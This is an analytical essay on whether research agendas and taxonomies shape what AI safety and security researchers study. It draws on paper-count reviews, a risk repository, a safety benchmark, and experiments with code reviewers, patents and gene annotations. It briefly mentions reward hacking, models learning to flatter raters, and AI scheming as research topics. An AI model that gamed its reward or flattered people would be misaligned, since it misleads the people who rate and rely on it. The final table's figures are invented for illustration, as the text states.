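No study appears to have counted papers on each of the five, but three reviews sorted safety research into categories that include some of the five. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, published up to November 2023, into eight types of risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) extended the collection to 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to find and classify 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

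| Problem | 383 papers | 1,780 papers | 2,182 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | No main category | An example under AI ethics | No category |
| Reward hacking | Split between two types of risk | Part of "lack of control enforcement" | No category |
| Scalable oversight | No main category | No main category | 113 papers |
| Safe exploration | Fifth of eight types | Widely studied | No category |
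| Distributional shift | Seventh of eight types | Frequently studied | Mostly outside the definition of safety |

How the researchers collected papers may explain why distributional shift appears much more popular in the second review than in the first. For the 383 papers, they searched databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" would have brought in many papers on noisy data, which were the largest type. They also classed some work on unfamiliar inputs as noisy data, although it could equally count as distributional shift. For the later review, they added papers from 35 laboratories and other research groups. The 383 may also slightly favour topics on the list, because the researchers followed citations from eleven starting points, including *Concrete Problems*.

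Silva took the categories from research agendas published in 2025. A problem that those agendas no longer mentioned would have had no category, even if it had been the subject of many papers in 2020.

Even with these uncertainties, the five problems clearly fared differently. Researchers were already studying safe exploration and distributional shift, and they continued to do so. Scalable oversight went from fairly little research to about 5 per cent of Silva's safety papers. Researchers still study reward hacking, but side effects have nearly disappeared as a topic under that name. Marking a gap may have helped some of the three thinly studied problems, but it did not help them all.

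Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in Silva's count, with 761 papers, or 35 per cent, but it was not among the five on the list. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422 papers and alignment training 398. Olah, one of the list's two lead authors, became known for interpretability, so he evidently did not treat the list as a limit on what to study. Arb Research, in its review of technical AI safety work in 2025, names him among the people trying to reverse-engineer models.

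### Why some grew and others faded

A change in technology probably explains part of the pattern. In 2016 many researchers were excited about agents that learn by trial and reward, such as programs that play video games. The field then turned to language models. The problem of side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase, applies less directly to a chatbot. But somebody has to judge a chatbot's answers, including those too long or too technical to check properly, so scalable oversight became a practical problem for every company that trained one. Reward hacking also remained relevant, because a model that learns from people's ratings may learn to flatter them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put flattery in the same category as reward hacking.

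Amodei and colleagues suggested two technological reasons why few people had studied side effects and reward hacking: side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in dangerous ways.

Side effects are also hard to define. A designer could penalise the robot according to the distance between the office's present state and its starting state, but then the robot would try to stop anyone else from changing the office. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is already carrying a heavy box. Measuring distance is difficult too, because a spinning fan could count as an unchanging object or as one that constantly changes. Amodei and colleagues describe all these difficulties in the paper, so anyone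 who read it looking for a topic would have known about them.

Researchers seem to prefer problems they can measure. In Silva's sample, 94 per cent of safety papers used automatic measurements and about 1 per cent studied people. Arb Research concedes that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers can already write papers about.

Researchers who write a problem list can also go on to work on its problems. In 2018 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, joined Geoffrey Irving in proposing that AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge questions too hard to answer alone. This was an early proposal for scalable oversight, one of the problems on the list. They might well have proposed it even without the list.

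Employers' interests are another possible influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 255 safety and reliability papers from AI companies and found them concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment, with little on what happens after release. Companies need that work to sell a product. But the study also found hardly any corporate research on agents, which companies were already trying to sell, so commercial need does not fully explain the pattern.

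The timing of the field's growth offers little evidence that the list caused it. Silva found 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4 per cent of all papers at the ten conferences. That surge began seven years after the list and soon after the release of ChatGPT. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's earlier collection shows growth from 2016, the year of the list, but they attribute it partly to the spread of deep learning.

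Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the list turned philosophers' concerns about powerful AI into a technical agenda, from which work on alignment and interpretability emerged. They present this as history and do not test it. The five problems could have shaped the field's vocabulary without determining how researchers divided their time.

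### A second list, five years later

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that this is a wider view of safety than the 2016 list. Systemic safety, for example, includes the danger that AI makes cyberattacks easier, which involves an attacker rather than an accident in a model's design.

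Whether the list drew researchers to monitoring depends on how monitoring is defined. "Lack of monitoring" was the second most common type of risk among Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers, because they included interpretability and some work on privacy. Silva counted interpretability separately and found 18 papers on monitoring. Neither study gives yearly figures for Hendrycks's four headings, so there is no good way to compare research before and after 2021.

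### The line between safety and ethics

The label "safety" may affect which harms researchers study, if people who consider themselves safety researchers leave certain harms to others. Many researchers who study discrimination, privacy and accountability call their field AI ethics and have their own conferences.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

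Roytburg and Miller's method makes some of this separation inevitable. They labelled papers by keywords and researchers by their papers. A safety paper written by two people counts towards both of their labels, so neither can be purely an ethics researcher, and two people with opposite labels can never have worked together. The study compared its result with the result from randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't remove the problem.

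Silva asked what the division between safety and ethics leaves out. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race in the title or abstract. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. A second measurement avoids that problem. Of 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. This shows that researchers use the two vocabularies for different harms, but not that the label keeps anyone away from a subject, since people may choose the subject first and the label afterwards.

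Silva also thinks AI companies' published safety frameworks influence research by determining which tests get built. Most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. But the four categories in Silva's count closest to those concerns, including scheming by AI systems and biological risk, have only 28 papers in total, or 1.3 per cent, so any influence the frameworks had on these conferences appears to have been small. They could still have influenced the work Silva left out, which includes company reports, workshops and the conference tracks for data sets and benchmarks.

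Estimates of the field's size depend just as much on definitions. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched leading AI conferences by keyword, found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total. Silva found roughly half that share. The most popular subject is "information hazards" in *Brainrot* but interpretability in Silva's count.

### Seventy-four lists in one

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined existing lists of AI risks into one database. The group, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found 17,288 possibly relevant records and selected 43 documents that classify AI risks. Experts later suggested more, bringing the total to 74. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from these documents.

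The group sorted the risks by trying to fit them into an existing taxonomy and changing it wherever they did not fit. They did this twice, producing two schemes. One classifies risks by cause: whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after release. The other has seven broad domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 narrower ones. About 13 per cent of the entries were too vague for the domain scheme or were not really risks.

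The average document covers 8 of the 24 narrower domains. Only 7 per cent of documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems. Research papers on these subjects seem scarce too. Silva counted 19 on multi-agent safety and one on AI welfare.

The repository's rules may exaggerate such gaps. Slattery and colleagues excluded any document about a single kind of risk, so they would have left out even a detailed taxonomy of multi-agent risks. Philosophers who write about AI welfare also seldom publish at the conferences that Silva examined.

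The group publicised the gaps in 2024, when the repository had 43 documents. FM Magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* quoted Slattery's warning about "collective blind spots" and reported that 2 per cent of the frameworks (one document) covered AI welfare. By 2026 two documents covered it, so only one of the 31 additions seems to have done so. Some of the 31 may have been written before the warning, but there is no sign that publicising this gap led many people to fill it.

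Later work by the same group compares the attention risks receive with their importance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to judge how much harm each of the 24 risks could do within five years. The five they rated most severe included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and concentration of power.

The group also worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to see which risks are covered by laws and other governance documents. The pilot, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used a language model to classify more than 950 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five least covered risks are concentration of power, AI welfare, multi-agent risks, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work.

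Concentration of power therefore looks neglected by a measure that does not rely on counting research papers. But MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the documents are mostly American federal proposals in English. Other governments may pay more attention to this risk. The experts also judged only the repository's 24 categories, so they could not have rated a danger outside those categories as severe or neglected.

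### From hazard category to test question

A category affects research most directly when someone turns it into a test that others use. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that produces standard tests for AI, released version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. Its working group chose a situation to test, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and drew up 13 hazard categories.

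The group then wrote tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It had not yet written tests for defamation, elections, intellectual property, privacy, sexual content or specialised advice.

The group wrote short phrases about particular acts and put them into templates to produce the questions. For example, one template could turn a phrase about shoplifting, which would belong under non-violent crimes, into a request for instructions, and another could turn it into a question about whether to shoplift. The templates represented typical, malicious and vulnerable users, and yielded 43,090 test items. A program then judged whether the model's replies were safe. A model that readily revealed private information could have scored very well, because privacy was one of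 the categories without tests.

MLCommons closed most of the gap within a year. The full version, AILuminate, came out in December 2024 with 12 categories, including privacy and defamation. An openly acknowledged gap had led to new tests, although MLCommons itself had both acknowledged the gap and worked to fill it. Meanwhile, Meta had trained Llama Guard 2, a program that screens chatbots' conversations, on 11 of the original 13 categories, so the list was used in products as well as tests.

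The format of a test can exclude a hazard even when the list of risks could include it. *Brainrot* argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills among people who rely on it. MLCommons could add both as categories, but its benchmark scores one reply at a time, and these harms develop over weeks or months. Testing for them would require a study of people, which hardly any of Silva's safety papers included.

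### Coordination and its price

People usually defend problem lists by saying that a small field has to coordinate. Without a common vocabulary, researchers can misunderstand each other or repeat each other's work. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which refers to leaks of training data in some frameworks and freedom from government surveillance in others. A list can also suggest who should work on which problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes through each stage of risk management and matches the unsolved problems with the organisations best placed to work on them.

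Critics worry that a list can fix the field's scope too early. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which could lead readers to overlook causes outside the design, such as a hospital's decision to use a system it had not tested. Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems, matched each to a real case, and looked for aspects of the case that existing frameworks did not address properly. Amodei and colleagues did acknowledge that privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy were worthwhile subjects that their paper would not cover.

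Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, similarly worries that framing AI safety as the prevention of human extinction can crowd out other research. Her review gives little sign that this had happened by late 2023. Very few of the 383 papers it covered dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. Any crowding out would have to be in funding or public debate, which the review did not measure, or in later research.

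With so many competing lists, it is now harder for any one of them to determine the field's view. Most of the 74 documents in the MIT repository appeared after 2020, so *Concrete Problems* had far fewer competitors in 2016 than a new list would have today. Many recent lists also carry caveats about their authority. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, for example, warns that it is probably biased towards the areas its author knew best.

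Arb Research went further and tried to describe current work without saying what people should do. But it also hopes to "help new researchers orient", so its record could still influence what they choose to study. The record mostly covers problems that already lend themselves to papers, so newcomers who rely on it will see less of the problems that nobody has yet worked out how to study.

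## Experiments on whether categories redirect search

Experimenters can't withhold a taxonomy from half of the world's security researchers and compare what the two halves study. They can, however, give a list to some reviewers and not others, and patent offices occasionally reclassify thousands of old inventions at once. Both situations provide better causal evidence than publication counts. But both involve people searching a document or a database, which is a much narrower task than choosing what to research.

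### Code reviewers with a checklist

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. About 71 per cent had at least three years of professional experience. The experimenters had planted two flaws in the code, both of types listed in CWE. One wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log (CWE-209). The other scrambled passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered unsafe (CWE-327).

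One group got ordinary code review instructions. The experimenters told the other three groups to look for security problems. Of those three, one also got a checklist of 22 questions adapted from OWASP's list of 78, and another got a shorter version with seven questions that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the passwords in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
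| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Developers told to look for security problems found 54 per cent of the flaws, counting both flaws together, while those without that instruction found 12 per cent. The instruction therefore made them about four and a half times as likely to find a flaw. Braz and colleagues report that it made them eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. They also cite a similar result for writing code, from a study in which other researchers gave 40 students a programming task. None of the 20 students given plain instructions stored passwords securely, but 12 of the 20 asked for a secure solution did so to some extent.

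The checklists made no detectable difference, although both flaws were on both lists. But the groups were small, and given the margins of error in the study's statistical model, the longer checklist could have cut the odds of finding the passwords in the log by more than half or nearly quadrupled them. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed may have been more patient in some groups than in others.

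The developers' explanations suggest that attention mattered more than ability, at least for the log flaw. Nine of the developers with ordinary instructions said they missed it because they were thinking about something other than security. The only one in that group who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. A category learned at work may have had the same effect as the experimenters' instruction.

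These results give limited support to the view that taxonomies steer researchers. A very broad category, "security", changed what people found, but dividing it into finer categories had no measurable additional effect. Attack researchers are already looking for security problems, so a taxonomy would have to influence them through its finer categories.

The experiment can't show whether a checklist creates blind spots, because the experimenters planted no flaw that the checklists left out. If they added a third, unlisted flaw and people with a checklist missed it more often than people with only the general instruction, the list would have narrowed their search. The experimenters also tried to remove every other fault from the code, so they couldn't tell whether looking for security problems made reviewers overlook ordinary bugs.

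The same test would work for the STRIDE checklist of threats. One group would examine a design using STRIDE's six headings, and another would examine it without them. Judges who didn't know which group had produced each answer would count the threats that fit no heading. The headings are broad, so the experimenters might struggle to find a realistic system with enough threats that fall outside them.

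### Faults outside the target

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested something close to narrowing. They asked 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to find faults in the written requirements for two control systems, one for the water level in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The first document was 24 pages long and had 42 known faults, and the second was 31 pages long and had 26. The experimenters had planted none of them.

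All the students received a taxonomy that sorted faults into eight classes, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Some used only the taxonomy, and others also had a checklist of questions based on it. The rest followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one group of faults, and each member of a team had a different scenario. Everyone had two hours for each document.

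Students with a scenario found more of the faults it targeted and were no worse than the other students at finding the rest. This is direct evidence that a targeted method need not make people miss other faults. The three scenarios together covered fewer than half of the known faults, so there were many untargeted faults that students could have missed.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams with scenarios found 38 per cent of the faults, and the other teams found 21 per cent. Students had found 51 per cent with scenarios and 35 per cent without. Checklists didn't help the students, and professionals who used them found about 16 per cent of faults, compared with 26 per cent for those who had only the taxonomy. The professional figures come from only twelve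 inspections, and Porter and Votta did not check again whether people with scenarios missed other faults.

Porter and Votta think checklists fail because their questions are too general and come with no method for answering them. If so, an entry in an attack taxonomy may have little influence by itself. A benchmark or a program for running attacks is more like a scenario, since it gives a researcher a next step. The tools whose targets came from CWE's hardware entries fit this explanation, because their builders needed the code examples as well as the categories.

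Every reviewer in the experiment had the taxonomy, so the results can't show what people would have found without one. The experimenters also counted only faults they knew about, so the scores would have missed any fault that nobody's categories covered.

Reviewers also face a milder trade-off than researchers do. A reviewer looking for one kind of fault in a two-hour inspection can still notice others on the same page, but a doctoral student who spends three years on evasion attacks can't spend those years on availability attacks. Categories could therefore narrow what a field studies even if they don't limit what reviewers find.

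### New labels on old patents

To decide whether an invention is new, patent examiners search earlier patents, with the help of classification codes, and cite the relevant ones. In January 2013 the American patent office began using a new group of codes for climate-related technology. These codes cut across the existing branches of the classification, so an efficient engine and an efficient building could carry related labels. Patents that had been public for years also received the new codes, which changed their classification without changing the inventions.

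In *Classification as Search Infrastructure*, Hötte, Barbieri and Jee (2026) used this change as a natural experiment. They paired 6,419 newly labelled patents with as many other green patents whose classification had not changed around that date. The patents in each pair came from the same year and examining unit, and the two groups had similar citation records over the previous three years. The researchers then measured how soon and how often later applications cited each patent over the next 24 months.

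They used the same method for a revision in August 2020, when the green category was well established. Some patents gained codes, while others lost a code but stayed in the green category because they had another one. The table gives the results for citations that examiners added.

| Change | Pairs of patents | Rate of first citations | Average timing | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
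| New category, 2013 | 6,419 | 25% higher | 26 days sooner | No detectable change |
| Extra codes, 2020 | 9,556 | 13% lower | 8 days later | 10% fewer |
| Codes removed, 2020 | 46,420 | 14% higher | 8 days sooner | 12% more |

The rate is the chance, at any given moment, that a patent not yet cited since the change will be cited. Examiners cited relevant patents sooner with the new category, but there is no clear sign that they cited them more often. The best estimate is a 5 per cent increase in citations, with a range from a 3 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. If attack taxonomies worked in the same way, a new entry might bring some papers forward by a few months without changing the class's share of research in the longer run.

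Hötte and colleagues attribute the different results to how much work a search takes. Before 2013, examiners looking for green inventions had to guess which branches to search, and the new category gave them one place to look. By 2020, examiners had learned where to look, and extra codes meant more places to check. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from citations, not from watching examiners search.

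If the explanation is right, adding the nine-hundredth entry to CWE might do less good than adding the first entry on a new subject. But the evidence that extra codes do harm is weaker than the evidence that a new category helps. The slowdown disappeared when Hötte and colleagues counted citations to the published applications instead of to the patents granted later, although the patents in that comparison were less well matched.

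The new category had less effect on applicants, who also cite earlier patents. Their rate of first citations rose by about 7 per cent, which could be chance, although by another calculation their first citations came about 14 days sooner. Hötte and colleagues expected this difference because examiners have to define and document a search, while applicants often cite what they already know. A security researcher is probably more like an applicant, although a tester who works through CWE before a product's release is closer to an examiner.

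The label was not assigned at random, so Hötte and colleagues checked whether the paired patents were already diverging before it was assigned by running the same comparisons on earlier periods, when the change could not yet have had an effect. For examiners and the 2013 category, they found no significant difference in any of these tests. For applicants and the codes removed in 2020, they found a significant difference in all ten tests on citation counts, so they do not treat the result for that case as causal.

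The American office made other changes at about the same time. It began replacing its entire classification system in January 2013, and in October 2020 it changed how it assigned applications to examiners. Comparing patents within the same office only partly solves this problem, because the changes may have affected green patents differently from other patents.

Hötte and colleagues studied inventions that already existed, and this is the most important limit on applying their results to the dispute about attack taxonomies. They did not ask whether having a category led engineers to invent more green technology, the equivalent of researchers moving to a newly listed attack class. The study is good evidence that categories affect how quickly people find existing work, particularly people whose job requires them to use the categories.

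### Genes with many labels and genes with few

Research on human genes is a closer parallel because biologists choose which genes to study. Many of them use the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Curators read published papers and label each gene with terms from this vocabulary. These labels are called annotations.

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured how unevenly annotations are spread across genes using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number and close to 1 if a few genes have nearly all of them. It rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from about 32,000 to 185,000. Of the several growth patterns they simulated, the closest match was one in which genes that started with many annotations gained a disproportionate share of the new ones.

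They also asked whether researchers were studying the right genes. For about a hundred diseases, they compared the number of papers linking a gene to the disease with evidence from gene activity in more than 41,000 patients. There was no correlation (−0.003). The number of papers was weakly correlated with the number of annotations (0.11), which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

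Haynes and colleagues suggest how annotations could direct research. An experiment that measures thousands of genes may pick out hundreds that seem to matter in a disease. To interpret them, biologists use software to find shared annotations, then follow up the genes that have them. A gene with no annotations cannot be matched with others, so it drops out of the analysis. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, a 2025 review, counts 611 protein-coding genes with no annotations, while one well-known gene belongs to more than 1,000 annotated groups.

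This clearly explains how a classification could lead researchers to overlook some topics, but the correlation does not show that it happens often. Annotations come from papers, so a widely studied gene will have many of them even if nobody uses them to choose a topic.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found strong evidence for other causes. They predicted the number of papers on each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features, without using annotations. The predictions correlated at 0.64 with the actual counts, and 15 of the features did nearly as well as all 430. Many of the 15, such as a gene's length and how much protein it produces, affect how easy the gene is to study.

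Earlier research mattered too. The 16 per cent of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on the matching genes in laboratory animals such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. These predictions do not prove cause. But the popular genes had an early start, and the annotation records that Haynes and colleagues used begin in 2001, so those annotations cannot have made the genes popular initially.

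Importance explains only part of why some genes are studied more than others. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but received about 13 times as much attention.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough test of whether annotations made the concentration worse. Annotations became much more unequal between 2001 and 2017, but according to Stoeger and colleagues, the inequality in papers per gene has stayed constant since 2000. If annotations had increasingly drawn researchers to the same genes, papers should have become more unequal too. Annotations could still have preserved an inequality that new technology would otherwise have reduced, just as an accurate attack taxonomy could slow a field's move to new dangers.

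Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which biologists drop neglected genes. In 148 experiments on gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change at least once. The titles and abstracts of the resulting papers named 161 of them, and these were much better studied than the rest. So the biologists had detected the neglected genes but left them out of their titles and abstracts.

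Haynes and colleagues expect annotations to matter at that stage. But Richardson and colleagues tested 45 possible influences and found that 33 were associated with whether a gene appeared in a title or abstract. One of the most informative was whether a shared collection stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Another was the number of earlier papers on the gene, which rises so closely with its annotations that their effects are hard to separate. Papers that focus on obscure genes have tended to receive more citations, so fear of being ignored would be a poor reason to avoid them.

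Publicity about the neglect has not ended it. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, found that annotations remained very unequal from 2013 to 2022, even though a project to study neglected proteins began in 2017. The inequality might have been worse without the project. Still, the finding suggests that researchers may not fill a gap just because a taxonomy shows it. Some of the neglected genes are also harder to work with. They tend to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, according to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*.

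Datasets and code influence which vulnerabilities security researchers study, much as reagents and laboratory animals influence which genes biologists study. The popularity of C programs in public datasets explains more of researchers' choices than the order of MITRE's Top 25 does. However, biologists can count the genes that nobody studies because they have a nearly complete list of human genes, while security researchers have no such list of possible attacks.

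### How to measure the effect in security

Researchers could apply the patent study's method to attack classes by choosing one class that entered a taxonomy and a similar one that did not, then counting the papers on each for several years before and after the listing. The change in the unlisted class shows what would probably have happened to the listed class anyway, for example because the whole field was growing. Subtracting that change from the change in the listed class gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the taxonomy's effect.

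All the numbers in this table are invented. The listed class enters the taxonomy at the start of year 4.

| Papers per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed class | 18 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 24 | 46 |
| Unlisted class | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 28 |

The estimate is (46 − 24) − (28 − 22) = 16 extra papers a year, but the taxonomy could account for only four of them. Before the listed class entered the taxonomy, it was already growing by six papers a year, while the unlisted class was growing by two. If the listed class had continued at that pace without the taxonomy, it would have had 36, 42 and 48 papers in the last three years, an average of 42. The same calculation would then have given (42 − 24) − (28 − 22) = 12 extra papers a year.

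This error is likely, because people tend to add a class to a taxonomy once researchers have become interested in it. MITRE, for example, added its entries on transient execution six years after Spectre and Meltdown. The opposite error is also possible if a class is added when interest is at its peak, because a natural decline afterwards could hide a real effect.

The listed class was already growing faster before the taxonomy could have had any effect. Between years 1 and 3, it gained 12 papers and the unlisted class gained 4, a difference of 8 papers in two years, or 4 a year. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are three years apart, so this earlier trend alone would produce a difference of 3 × 4 = 12 papers. Subtracting that from the total difference of 16 leaves 4.

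That correction assumes that the listed class would have kept pulling ahead by a constant number of papers. If it had pulled ahead by a constant percentage instead, the same figures would suggest that the taxonomy reduced the number of papers on that class by about 7 per cent. A safer method is to compare the listed class with an unlisted one that was growing at the same pace beforehand, as Hötte and colleagues did by matching patents on their citation histories.

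The timing of the increase is another check. Papers take months to write and publish, so many that appear in the first year after the entry must have been begun before it. In the invented figures, the listed class is already four papers above its earlier trend in year 4. A real taxonomy would probably take longer to have its full effect, so such an early jump would be a reason to suspect another cause.

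The two classes can also affect each other. Suppose the entry leads researchers to write three papers a year on the listed class that they would otherwise have written on the unlisted one. The listed class gains three and the unlisted class loses three, so the estimate is six, twice the real gain. Similar classes make the fairest comparison, but they are also the easiest for researchers to move between. Tracking the shares of all the classes in the field would help show where the extra papers came from.

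A single pair of classes would in any case be too few. If papers appeared independently, the first estimate, 16, would typically be off by about 6 papers through chance alone. The estimate corrected for drift would typically be off by about 16, because it depends heavily on the counts in two early years. Detecting an effect of 4 papers would require reducing that error to 2, which would take around 65 similar pairs. NIST's taxonomy has too few classes for this. CWE is much larger and records when each class was added, so it might have enough pairs, provided that each class had enough papers to count.
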